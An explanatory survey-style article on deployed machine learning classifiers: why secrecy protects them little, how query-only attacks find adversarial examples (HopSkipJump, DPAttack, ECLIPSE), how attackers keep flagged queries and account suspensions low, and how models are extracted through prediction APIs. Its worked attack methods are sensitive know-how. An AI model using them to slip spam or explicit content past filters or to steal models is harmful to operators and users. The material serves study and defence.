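# Secrecy and updatability of deployed machine learning models, and how access to a model helps attackers fool it

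## What does a secret model hide, and why is it hard to keep it secret, usable and up to date?

A deployed model is a trained machine learning model in real use, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner on a laptop or a camera system that matches faces. Most research on attacking such models concerns classifiers, which assign each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate. The organisation that deploys a classifier usually wants to keep its workings secret, because they cost money to produce and because someone who knows them can design inputs that fool it. The organisation also wants people to use the model, and it wants to repair the model when someone finds a way around it. It can rarely achieve all three goals at once, and what it gives up depends mostly on where the model runs.

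Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues write a model as a function h_θ(x) in *SoK*, their 2018 survey of security in machine learning. Here x is the input, as a list of numbers, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the function's outputs agree with the training data. A classifier's output is most often a probability for each class. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the deployed model computes h_θ(x) for each new input. Lohn (2020) notes in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, that some operators let a model keep training while it is in use.

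Anyone who has a model's weights and knows its architecture (the structure of its computation) can reproduce its answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might try to hide: the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any random choices the model makes while running, and even the ability to send it inputs. The paper says that realistic assumptions must, at minimum, let an attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. Under those assumptions, the defender can still hide the weights, the training data and the randomness.

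### Where the model runs

When a model runs on a server, the operator keeps the weights on its own machines. Users send inputs over a network and get answers back. To repair the model, the operator replaces it with a new version that does the same job, and every user gets the new version from then on.

An on-device model runs on hardware that the user controls, such as a phone or a car. If the weights are stored in an ordinary file, the user can copy them. A sealed model is an on-device model that the operator protects with encryption, obfuscation or special hardware, so that users see only its answers.

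Fixing a model in hardware seals it most tightly. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, describe HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas with the weights of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired in at fabrication. It runs that model roughly ten times faster than a graphics processor, on about a tenth of the power. The weights aren't secret, since Meta publishes them. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, proposes a similar chip partly to protect against copying. Its main limitation, according to Li, is that updating the model requires replacing the chip. Li thinks this suits products updated every one to two years, but concedes that Llama 3.1 followed Llama 3 within about three months. Wright and colleagues imagine new hardware about once a year. *Exstill* (November 2026), another chip design, avoids part of this problem by fixing only the architecture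 in silicon and loading the weights, so a new release needs a training run but no new chip. However, the loaded weights are again data in memory, where the operator has to protect them.

These arrangements differ in how much they expose the model's weights and its predictions. Every useful model exposes some predictions, because its users need them.

| Deployment | What an attacker can get | How the operator repairs the model |
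|---|---|---|
| Server | Answers, as many as the operator allows | Loads new weights on its own machines |
| Sealed model, loadable weights | Answers, usually with nobody counting; the weights if the seal breaks | Sends an update to every device and waits |
| Sealed model, weights in silicon | The same | Replaces the chip |
| Open on-device model | Weights and answers | Sends an update, and with it the new weights |

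A server can hide the weights and replace them quickly, but it must answer queries, and the answers carry information about the weights. A sealed device hides the weights for as long as the seal holds, but it is slow or impossible to update. An openly shipped model hides nothing. These are general patterns, not proven results, and mixed designs exist. The window of exposure, the time from a working attack to the replacement of the model it works on, can be short on a server and can last as long as the product when the weights are in silicon. A server could reveal less by answering fewer queries, but Lohn points out that a company that earns money on each use of its model has little interest in limiting use.

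### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

The attack that matters most here happens after deployment and leaves the model itself untouched. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to x, and take an x that the model classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars measure the size of the change, and ε is the budget. A common measure is the largest change to any single coordinate, so no pixel in an image changes by more than ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition of this kind and explains the budget by assuming that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so any change in the model's classification must be an error. The assumption works better for photographs than for software, because a malware author can rewrite as much of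 a program as necessary, provided it still does its damage.

How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. With query access, also called black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. These may be confidence scores or, with label-only access, just the chosen class. Authors use these terms differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls partial knowledge "gray-box", while Papernot and colleagues apply "white box" to an attacker with only some inside information.

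### A filter with two weights

A very small model shows what the weights are worth to an attacker. Suppose a spam filter takes two measurements of a message. The first rises with the number of suspicious links, and the second rises with the share of ordinary, personal wording. The filter computes

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), with w = (2, −1) and b = 0,

where w·x multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds the results, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The filter blocks a message that scores above 0.5, which happens exactly when w·x + b is positive. A spammer's message has x = (1, 0.5). Then w·x = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, the score is 0.82, and the filter blocks it.

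A spammer who knows w can work out the best change directly, without searching. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so lowering the first measurement and raising the second both lower the score. Moving each by 0.6 gives (0.4, 1.1). Now w·x = 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, the score is 0.43, and the message goes through. In general, the best change within a budget of ε lowers w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Since w·x started at 1.5, any budget above 0.5 is enough to get the message through.

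A spammer who doesn't know the weights could still guess. Moving both coordinates up or down by 0.6 can produce scores of 0.43, 0.71, 0.89 or 0.96, and only one of these four changes gets through. The number of sign patterns doubles with every further input, and most patterns barely change the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculate the effect for an attacker who knows the weights. With n weights of average size m, the sum moves by εmn, which grows with n although no single input moves by more than ε. Random changes of the same size largely cancel, and for equal weights they typically move the sum by only εm√n. With 10,000 inputs, knowing the signs therefore typically makes the change in the sum 100 times larger. The attack uses only the signs of the weights. The spammer didn't need to know that the first weight was 2 and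 not 3, so an attacker can benefit from much less than a full copy of the model.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a model of the same form, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people can still read the altered images. For a neural network, the attacker replaces w with the gradient, which measures how the training loss J changes with each input number, and sets δ = ε · sign(∇J). This is called the fast gradient sign method. It is the best possible attack on the small filter but only an approximation of the best attack on a deep network. The same 0.25 shift still made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

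Lohn shows how little effort it can take to fool a model when the attacker has an exact copy of it. Lohn started with a photograph of a Georgetown University building, which an image classifier labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence, and altered it so that it looked the same to people but the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The code took no more than 20 lines and ran in about a second. Lohn compares having the copy to an army recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage. Without the copy, the altered picture would still have a good chance of fooling other classifiers, but making them label it a triceratops would be harder. Secrecy therefore takes away some of the attacker's control over which mistake the model makes. This does little to protect a spam filter, which has only two classes, because any mistake on a spam message is the one the spammer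 wants.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Security engineers have long distrusted secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher system work without being secret, cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and let the correspondents change the key at will. Cryptographers now say that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made "open design" one of their principles for computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), partly reprinted in Levchenko's lecture *Principles* (2017). They argued that outsiders can review an open mechanism without weakening it. They also argued that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, and a model on a million phones is such a system.

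Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They write that anyone evaluating a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works inside. One reason is that a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not follow. White-box tests have since become the most common kind in the field, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

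Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, argues that secrecy gains an operator little in practice. An insider can leak the model, or someone who owns a device that runs it can reverse-engineer the software. Attackers who don't have the model can send it chosen inputs, train a substitute on its answers, and find adversarial examples that fool the substitute. These examples often fool the original model too, because different models tend to make the same errors.

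Both routes take work, however, and that is the argument for secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that people used to military security accept that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it, but would still keep the design secret because this can make breaking in harder and, especially, raise the risk of detection. Papernot also grants that hiding a model's gradients makes an attack harder, and quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson's view that real-world security is a matter of raising thresholds.

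Good figures for the added cost are scarce. Li estimates that wiring the weights into silicon raises the cost of extracting them from about $2,000 to more than $50,000, with three to six months of work under electron microscopes. This is a projection for a chip that Li had simulated and partly prototyped but not fabricated. Li acknowledges that measuring the chip's power use might make extraction cheaper, and does not price attacks that use queries. The attacker also pays only once, since every chip in the series carries the same weights and an attack designed on one should work on all. An added cost protects a model only when it is large compared with what the attacker stands to gain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes a related point about time, that a model has not become more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

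A cipher's key is small and easy to change, so the cipher's user can do more than make attacks harder. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence should rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A model's weights meet neither requirement well. Replacing them requires retraining, and Lohn judges that this takes more resources than finding a new attack. Every answer the model gives is computed from the weights and so reveals something about them.

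A cipher works equally well with any random key, so a new key need have nothing in common with the old one. A model's weights can't be replaced so freely, because the model must still do its task. The owner of the two-weight filter cannot switch from (2, −1) to (−2, 1), because the filter would then pass spam and block ordinary mail. Any replacement that still works will probably have a positive first weight and a negative second one, and those signs were all the spammer used. Model owners also lack the kind of security proof that exists for some cryptographic systems. NIST states that widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that defences for them are mostly empirical.

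Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a real key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a transformation that depends on a secret key inside the classifier and leaves everything else public, following Kerckhoffs's principle, but this complicates training. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a key just before the model receives it. Changing that key requires retraining the model to match, which takes about as much work as making a new model. The 2020 defence also assumes that the attacker never sees the model's outputs under the correct key. A public service can't meet this assumption because it gives those outputs to anyone who queries it.

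## How can an attacker fool a model using only its answers?

Anyone who can query a model can use its answers to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker computes from the weights. Much of the research on these attacks has tried to reduce the number of queries this takes. Early label-only attacks needed more than 100,000 queries for one photograph. In 2026 an attack fooled commercial image-labelling services with about 20 queries.

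### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the model returns a confidence score s(x), as the two-weight spam filter does. The attacker changes one input number by a small amount h, queries the model again and divides the change in the score by h:

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ [s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)] / h,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This is a finite difference. An input of d numbers takes d queries of this kind plus one for the original input, so d + 1 in all. An attacker who queries on both sides, at x + h·eᵢ and x − h·eᵢ, gets a more accurate estimate for 2d queries.

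The spammer's message was x = (1, 0.5), and the filter has only two inputs, so three queries are enough. With h = 0.1 they give:

| Message | Score s | ln(s/(1 − s)) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.8176 | 1.5 |
| (1.1, 0.5) | 0.8455 | 1.7 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.8022 | 1.4 |

The scores alone give slopes of about 0.28 and −0.15. The signs are right, and the spammer needs nothing more.

The filter's score s is sigmoid(w·x + b), and ln(s/(1 − s)) undoes the sigmoid, so the last column lists w·x + b itself. The slopes in this column are 0.2/0.1 = 2 and −0.1/0.1 = −1, which are the filter's weights. Since 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 already equals the listed 1.5, b must be 0. Three queries are enough to recover the whole model because it has only three unknown numbers. A deep network has far more, and its gradient differs from one input to the next, so finite differences give the attacker only the slope at one point,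 which the attacker has to estimate again after each step.

Finite differences work badly when the model's score is very close to 0 or 1. If w·x + b were 9, the score would be 0.9999 to four decimals, and raising the first measurement by 0.1 would leave it at 0.9999. The spammer would have to use a larger h.

### Using fewer queries than there are inputs

Many image classifiers accept photographs of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. One gradient would take 150,529 queries. Microsoft's Azure face service by default lets a paying customer send ten requests per second, according to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025). At that rate the attacker would wait more than four hours for one gradient, and most attacks take many steps.

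The usual remedy is to change all the numbers at once, in a random direction. The attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, moves the input a short distance δ along each, and computes

gradient direction ≈ (1/B) Σ [s(x + δu_b) − s(x)]/δ · u_b.

The gradient estimate weights each random direction by how much it raised the score. When the number of input dimensions d is large, a single random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but over many directions the parts along the gradient add up and the rest mostly cancels. If the score is close to linear around x, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from B directions is about √(B/(B + d)), where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

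With 1,500 directions, about 1% of d, this comes to 0.1. A step along the estimate then changes the score a tenth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, but nearly 40 times as much as a typical random step. The attacker needs fewer queries only because they accept a rough direction. An accurate gradient would still take on the order of d queries.

Zeroth-order optimisation methods use only a function's values, not its derivatives. They are much older than adversarial examples. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) credit two earlier groups, led by Pin-Yu Chen and Andrew Ilyas, with bringing these methods to attacks on classifiers.

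Attackers can save more queries by treating neighbouring pixels together, since their gradients tend to be similar. The attack then has to search far fewer than 150,528 dimensions. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) repeated one small patch of changes like a tile across the picture. Starting from a plain grey image, this attack made the InceptionV3 network return any class the attacker chose, every time, after an average of 1,701 queries. It also fooled Clarifai's food-recognition service and Baidu's animal-recognition service.

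*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later attack called ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE takes finite differences at a random sample of pixels, then blurs the result so that each measurement also serves as a guess for the surrounding pixels. The blurring cut the median number of queries from 12,870 to 8,125. ECLIPSE also uses a substitute model on the attacker's own machine to choose which parts of the image to sample.

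### When the model returns only a class

When a service returns only labels, an attacker usually can't estimate the model's gradient from finite differences, because most small changes to an input leave its label unchanged and the difference is zero. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the model switches from one label to another. A label-only attack therefore has to find the boundary first.

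The attacker starts from any input that already gets the answer they want. Our spammer can use a harmless message, (0, 1), which has no suspicious links and plenty of personal wording. For an image, the attacker can blend in random noise until the label changes, or start from a picture of a particular class if they want that label.

Somewhere on the straight line from the spam message (1, 0.5) to the harmless message (0, 1), the filter stops blocking. The spammer finds the place by bisection, which means testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the switch:

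| Share of the way to (0, 1) | Message | Filter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.5, 0.75) | blocks |
| 75% | (0.25, 0.875) | passes |
| 62.5% | (0.375, 0.8125) | passes |
| 56.25% | (0.4375, 0.78125) | blocks |

After four queries, the spammer knows that the boundary lies between 56.25% and 62.5% of the way along the line. It is exactly 60% of the way, at (0.4, 0.8), where w·x = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Each further query halves the interval, so after ten queries it is about a thousandth of the line's length.

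A message just past (0.4, 0.8) gets through, but one of its measurements has moved by 0.6. A spammer who knew the weights would need to move each by only slightly more than 0.5. To do better, our spammer has to learn which way the boundary faces. HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, estimates this from random probes around the boundary point:

direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

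where φ is +1 if the model gets the probe wrong (here, if the filter passes it) and −1 if it gets it right. The attacker adds up the directions that lead to a mistake and subtracts the ones that don't. Suppose the spammer sends four probes at a distance of 0.1 from (0.4, 0.8):

| Direction u | Filter's answer | φ · u |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | blocks | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | passes | (−0.8, 0.6) |
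| (0, 1) | passes | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | blocks | (−1, 0) |

The average of the last column is (−0.6, 0.2). This estimate is only about 8 degrees off the best direction, (−2, 1), which is the weights with their signs reversed. Four probes won't always give an estimate this close, but again the signs are what matters.

The spammer now moves both measurements by 0.3 in the directions those signs give, from (0.4, 0.8) to (0.1, 1.1), which is safely past the boundary. Finally, the spammer brings the message back towards the original by bisecting again, this time on a cap on how much either measurement can change. The filter starts blocking when the cap falls to 0.5, at (0.5, 1), so this attack does as well as the white-box attack.

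One round is enough here because the filter's boundary is a straight line. A network's boundary curves, so HopSkipJump repeats the bisection, the probes and the step many times. It sends 100 probes in the first round and more in each later one. The step's length starts as the current distance from the original image divided by the square root of the round number, and the attack halves it until the new point fools the model. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a smooth boundary, the estimate's average direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so the probes usually get one answer more often than the other. To reduce the resulting noise, the attack subtracts the average φ from each φ before adding up.

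Single-bit answers are enough to estimate the direction when the attacker probes around a point on the boundary. About half the probes fall on each side, so each answer is as informative as one bit can be. Far from the boundary, every probe would get the same answer, which would be useless. If the boundary is flat and the number of probes B is much smaller than the number of input dimensions d, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about √(2B/(πd)) with labels alone, compared with √(B/d) with scores. The attacker therefore needs π/2, or about 1.6, times as many probes to get the same accuracy from labels. Withholding the scores adds to the attacker's work mainly because the attacker has to find the boundary and repeatedly return to it.

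### From 100,000 queries to 20

Boundary Attack, from 2018, was the first well-known attack of this type. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and tries random changes that bring it closer to the original image, keeping each one that still fools the model. It discards failed attempts, although they also show where the boundary is. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025), the attack originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find a minimal change to a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

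HopSkipJump also uses the failed attempts. Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs and a standard network, ResNet-50. The table gives the median distance between the altered image and the original. Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A distance of 9.8 equals changing every colour value by about 0.025.

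| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, a chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJump did slightly better with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack with 20,000. Reaching a chosen class was much harder. After 10,000 to 15,000 queries, HopSkipJump's changes were about as small as those of two white-box attacks, though the white-box attacks had to reach a chosen class. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 15,000 queries would have taken about eight minutes.

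The recent attacks that need the fewest queries look only for the signs of the gradient, which are all that the fast gradient sign method uses. The attacker picks a pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each colour value, and finds how far the image has to move along the pattern before the label changes. Then the attacker flips the signs in one block of the image, keeps the flip if the label now changes after a shorter move, and goes on to smaller blocks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, show that a search of this kind approaches the fast gradient sign method with enough queries.

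DPAttack, from January 2026, improves the search in two ways. The first is a better starting pattern, which takes almost no effort to find. The attack splits the image into small squares and breaks each into coarse and fine components, much as JPEG compression does. It then adds random noise, with the most noise in the components that vary most across the image, because networks tend to be sensitive to those components. The signs of the result form the pattern. On ResNet-50, the median image had to move only 0.069 along this starting pattern before the label changed, compared with 0.34 along a pattern of ordinary random noise.

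The second improvement is that DPAttack flips whole runs of equal signs, whereas earlier attacks cut the image into equal blocks regardless of the pattern. Using runs leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of about 150,000 separate values.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images, allowing each colour value to change by at most 0.05. ADBA, from 2025, was the strongest earlier attack in their comparison. The table shows how often each attack produced a wrong label.

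| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

The figures for HopSkipJump are hard to reconcile with its original evaluation, in which 5,000 queries reduced the largest change to 0.017 for the median image. More than half the images would therefore have met the 0.05 limit, but Liu and colleagues report 21% at 5,000 queries. They had changed the number of probes per round so that the attack could work within very small budgets, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison with ADBA is a more reliable guide to recent progress, and its results show a large advantage below 100 queries and a small one above 500.

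How a model was trained can matter more than how many queries the attacker has. DPAttack succeeded about half the time with 1,000 queries against an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples to resist them. It succeeded only 21% to 22.5% of the time against a similarly trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

### The 2026 tests on commercial services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four live image-labelling services, from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. They drew photographs at random from ImageNet, sent altered versions through ordinary registered accounts, and used only the top label returned. Any wrong label counted as a success. Liu and colleagues tried only one other attack, ADBA, because the services charge for queries. The table gives success rates under two limits on how much any colour value could change, with the average number of queries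 per successful attack in brackets.

| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |

These services kept their weights, architecture and training data secret, and the attack didn't use their scores. Such secrecy evidently did little to stop an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

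It's hard to say how precise these percentages are, because Liu and colleagues don't give the number of images or the cap on queries for these tests. Labelling services also make many mistakes without any attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), which studied attacks built on substitute models, found that Tencent's service labelled only 47% of unaltered images correctly and Baidu's 48.5%. A service that is wrong this often may be easy to push from one label to another. But weak labelling can't fully explain DPAttack's results, because ADBA would have benefited from it too, and under the tighter limit ADBA fooled Tencent's service only 33% of the time, less than half as often as DPAttack.

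The tests also leave out the harder task of making the model choose a particular class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their starting pattern may be of limited help there, since it contains no information about the class the attacker wants. The results are therefore more useful to a spammer, who only needs the model to misclassify a message, than to someone who wants a face recognition system to identify them as a particular employee.

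Limits on the rate of queries are much less useful against attacks this short. Azure's free face service allows 20 requests a minute, according to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. At that rate, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes more than eight hours, while one that needs 20 takes a minute. Even a service that compares each query with earlier ones may detect the attack too late. The system in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 images and 45 on ImageNet.

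### Queries that cost the attacker an account

Some queries are often riskier for the attacker than others, which a simple count of queries ignores. Salmani and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get explicit images past a social network's filter. A query that the filter lets through has little consequence, but one that it flags counts as a rule violation, and enough violations lead to suspension. According to their paper, an account on X can post 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after about five to ten violations. Ordinary label-only attacks stay close to the boundary between allowed and flagged images, so the filter flags about half of their queries. If X suspends an account at the tenth violation, the attacker loses it after about 20 posts.

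By this measure, even a 20-query attack could use up one account per image if the filter flagged half the queries. An attacker who can open accounts cheaply could still afford this, but it's a much larger obstacle than a rate limit.

An attacker can try to avoid flagged queries altogether. Earlier "stealthy" attacks did so by approaching the boundary in small steps from the safe side. However, these attacks treat unflagged queries as free, and Salmani and colleagues point out that they can send about a million of them for every 100 flagged ones. At ten violations per account, the 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. The million unflagged queries would take about 400, if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit. So they score attacks by total cost:

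cost = c × (flagged queries) + (unflagged queries),

where c is the price of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Older attacks in effect assumed that c is 1, and the stealthy ones that it is infinite.

For values of c in between, the attacker should test a point nearer the safe end instead of the midpoint. Salmani and colleagues choose the point that splits the interval in the ratio 1 to c. Suppose a blocked message counts nine times as much against our spammer as a delivered one. The spammer starts at the harmless message and tests a tenth of the way back towards the spam, then a tenth of what remains, and so on. On the earlier table's scale, the tests fall at 90%, 81%, 72.9%, 65.6% and 59% of the way from the spam to the harmless message. The filter passes the first four and blocks the fifth, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13. Ordinary bisection located the boundary about as precisely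 with four queries, but the filter blocked two of them, for a total of 2 + 18 = 20.

The advantage of uneven bisection over ordinary bisection grows with c. When a flagged query counts as much as 1,000 unflagged ones, the weighted total of queries is about 2.5 times as high for ordinary bisection as for the uneven version.

The random probes need a similar change, because about half of those around a boundary point get flagged. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the probes into the safe region, where fewer cross the boundary, and give more weight to those that do. Combining both changes improved on earlier attacks by up to 40% in some settings. Attackers can add the method to HopSkipJump and several of its successors with little alteration, so operators who penalise flagged queries should expect attackers to adapt.

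### How visible the altered images are

A short attack may also produce an image that a person or a simple detector can spot. Panebianco and colleagues compared ECLIPSE with three established attacks that use scores. SimBA changes one pixel value at a time, SimBA-DCT changes one frequency component at a time, and the Square Attack pastes coloured squares onto the image. The attacks had to make a laboratory network label pictures of cats as dogs.

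The researchers judged the results in three ways. They asked 127 people to rate how altered each image looked. They trained detectors to tell altered images from originals by their frequency patterns, and scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also compressed the images as JPEG files, as many websites do on upload, and counted the images for which the network's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

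| Attack | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered | Detector's score | Kept their effect after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 0.73 | 1% |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 0.50 | 19% |
| SimBA | 27% | 0.63 | 2% |
| Square Attack | 9% | 0.96 | 15% |

No attack did well on all three. The Square Attack needed comparatively few queries, but more than half the participants called its images "very much visible", and the detector caught nearly all of them. SimBA-DCT's changes were the hardest for people to notice, but compression removed almost all of their effect. ECLIPSE was the best compromise, with a median of 8,125 queries per image.

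Panebianco and colleagues also write that 89% of ECLIPSE's images succeeded after compression, but they counted an image as a success if it lost less than 0.3 of its confidence. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so a much smaller loss could undo the attack. The stricter figure of 19% is the better guide for an attacker whose images will be compressed. Compression is less of a problem for an attacker who queries the real service from the start, because the answers already reflect whatever the service does to an upload.

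The survey limited changes to 0.05 per colour value, as did the tighter of the two tests on commercial services. It didn't include DPAttack, but DPAttack moves nearly every value by the same amount, up or down, in patches that follow a coarse pattern. Liu and colleagues say its images look about as good as those from other sign-flipping attacks, and slightly worse than those from the remaining methods they tried. People who looked closely would probably notice the changes in many of these images. This matters where moderators review uploads, but hardly at all where software alone makes the decision.

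## Can an attacker copy the model and practise on the copy?

An attacker who works only from a service's answers has to start again with each new input, and the service receives every failed attempt. Someone with many inputs to disguise may prefer to use their queries to rebuild the model, which researchers call model extraction. With a copy on their own machine, the attacker can compute gradients and test alterations where the operator can't count or flag the attempts. The copy may match the original exactly, but usually it is a substitute model, which only behaves enough like the target to be useful.

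### Solving for the weights

The spammer in the running example recovered the filter's weights from three queries close to one message, but the queries could have been almost anywhere. Wherever the query is, ln(s/(1 − s)) equals w·x + b, so each score s gives the attacker a linear equation in which only w and b are unknown. A filter with d inputs has d weights and one constant. The attacker can therefore solve for all of them with d + 1 scored queries, as long as no equation follows from the others. For the two-weight filter, three simple queries work:

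| Query | Score | ln(s/(1 − s)) | What this equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1.99 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −0.99 | w₂ + b |

The spammer gets b = 0 and w = (1.99, −0.99). The true weights are (2, −1), and the small error arises because the scores are given to only two decimal places. The spammer can choose all three queries in advance and send them in one batch.

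Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on logistic regression, the kind of model the spam filter uses. They trained models on six datasets and copied each one with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features in each input, so training on a large, expensive dataset gives the owner no extra protection.

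A neural network's scores also give equations, but not linear ones. The attacker solves them approximately by searching for weights that reproduce the collected scores, much as ordinary training does with labels. Tramèr and colleagues did this with small networks that had one hidden layer of 20 units. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs with one query for every two parameters, and on 99.96% with five queries per parameter.

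This method takes a lot of queries for large networks. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so five queries per weight would come to more than 100 million. An attacker who accepts an inexact copy can use fewer. Tramèr and colleagues closely matched the probabilities of a simple face recogniser with 412,160 unknowns, using about one query for every ten unknowns.

Decision trees need a different attack. A tree sends each input through a series of tests, such as whether an income exceeds some threshold, until it reaches a "leaf" with a class and a confidence score. The score doesn't change smoothly with the input, so the attacker can't get a useful equation from it. But leaves often have different scores, so the attacker can use the score to identify which leaf an input reached. The attacker changes one feature at a time, notes when the score jumps, and finds the threshold by bisection.

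Tramèr and colleagues tested both attacks on live services from Amazon and BigML, attacking only models in their own accounts. Every copy in the table gave the same answers as the original on all the inputs they tried.

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
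| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The Amazon copies cost 7 and 15 cents. For the income model, Amazon converted each input into another form before passing it to the model, and only partly documented this step. The researchers worked out the conversion too, by looking for the input values at which the score changed.

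### Rounding the scores or removing them

A service might try to stop this by giving less precise scores. If the spam filter rounds to one decimal place, the three queries now return 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, and the spammer calculates b = 0 and w = (2.20, −0.85).

These weights are noticeably wrong, but both signs are right. On this copy, the original message (1, 0.5) needs a change of just over 0.58 in each measurement, compared with just over 0.5 on the real filter. A spammer who moves both by 0.6, as before, produces the same altered message, (0.4, 1.1), and it gets through. Rounding only makes the spammer change the message slightly more than necessary.

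Rounding can hide a small weight. If the first weight were 0.1, the score for (1, 0) would round to 0.5, and the weight would look like zero. If the service accepted it, the spammer could query (10, 0) instead, and the score would rise to 0.7.

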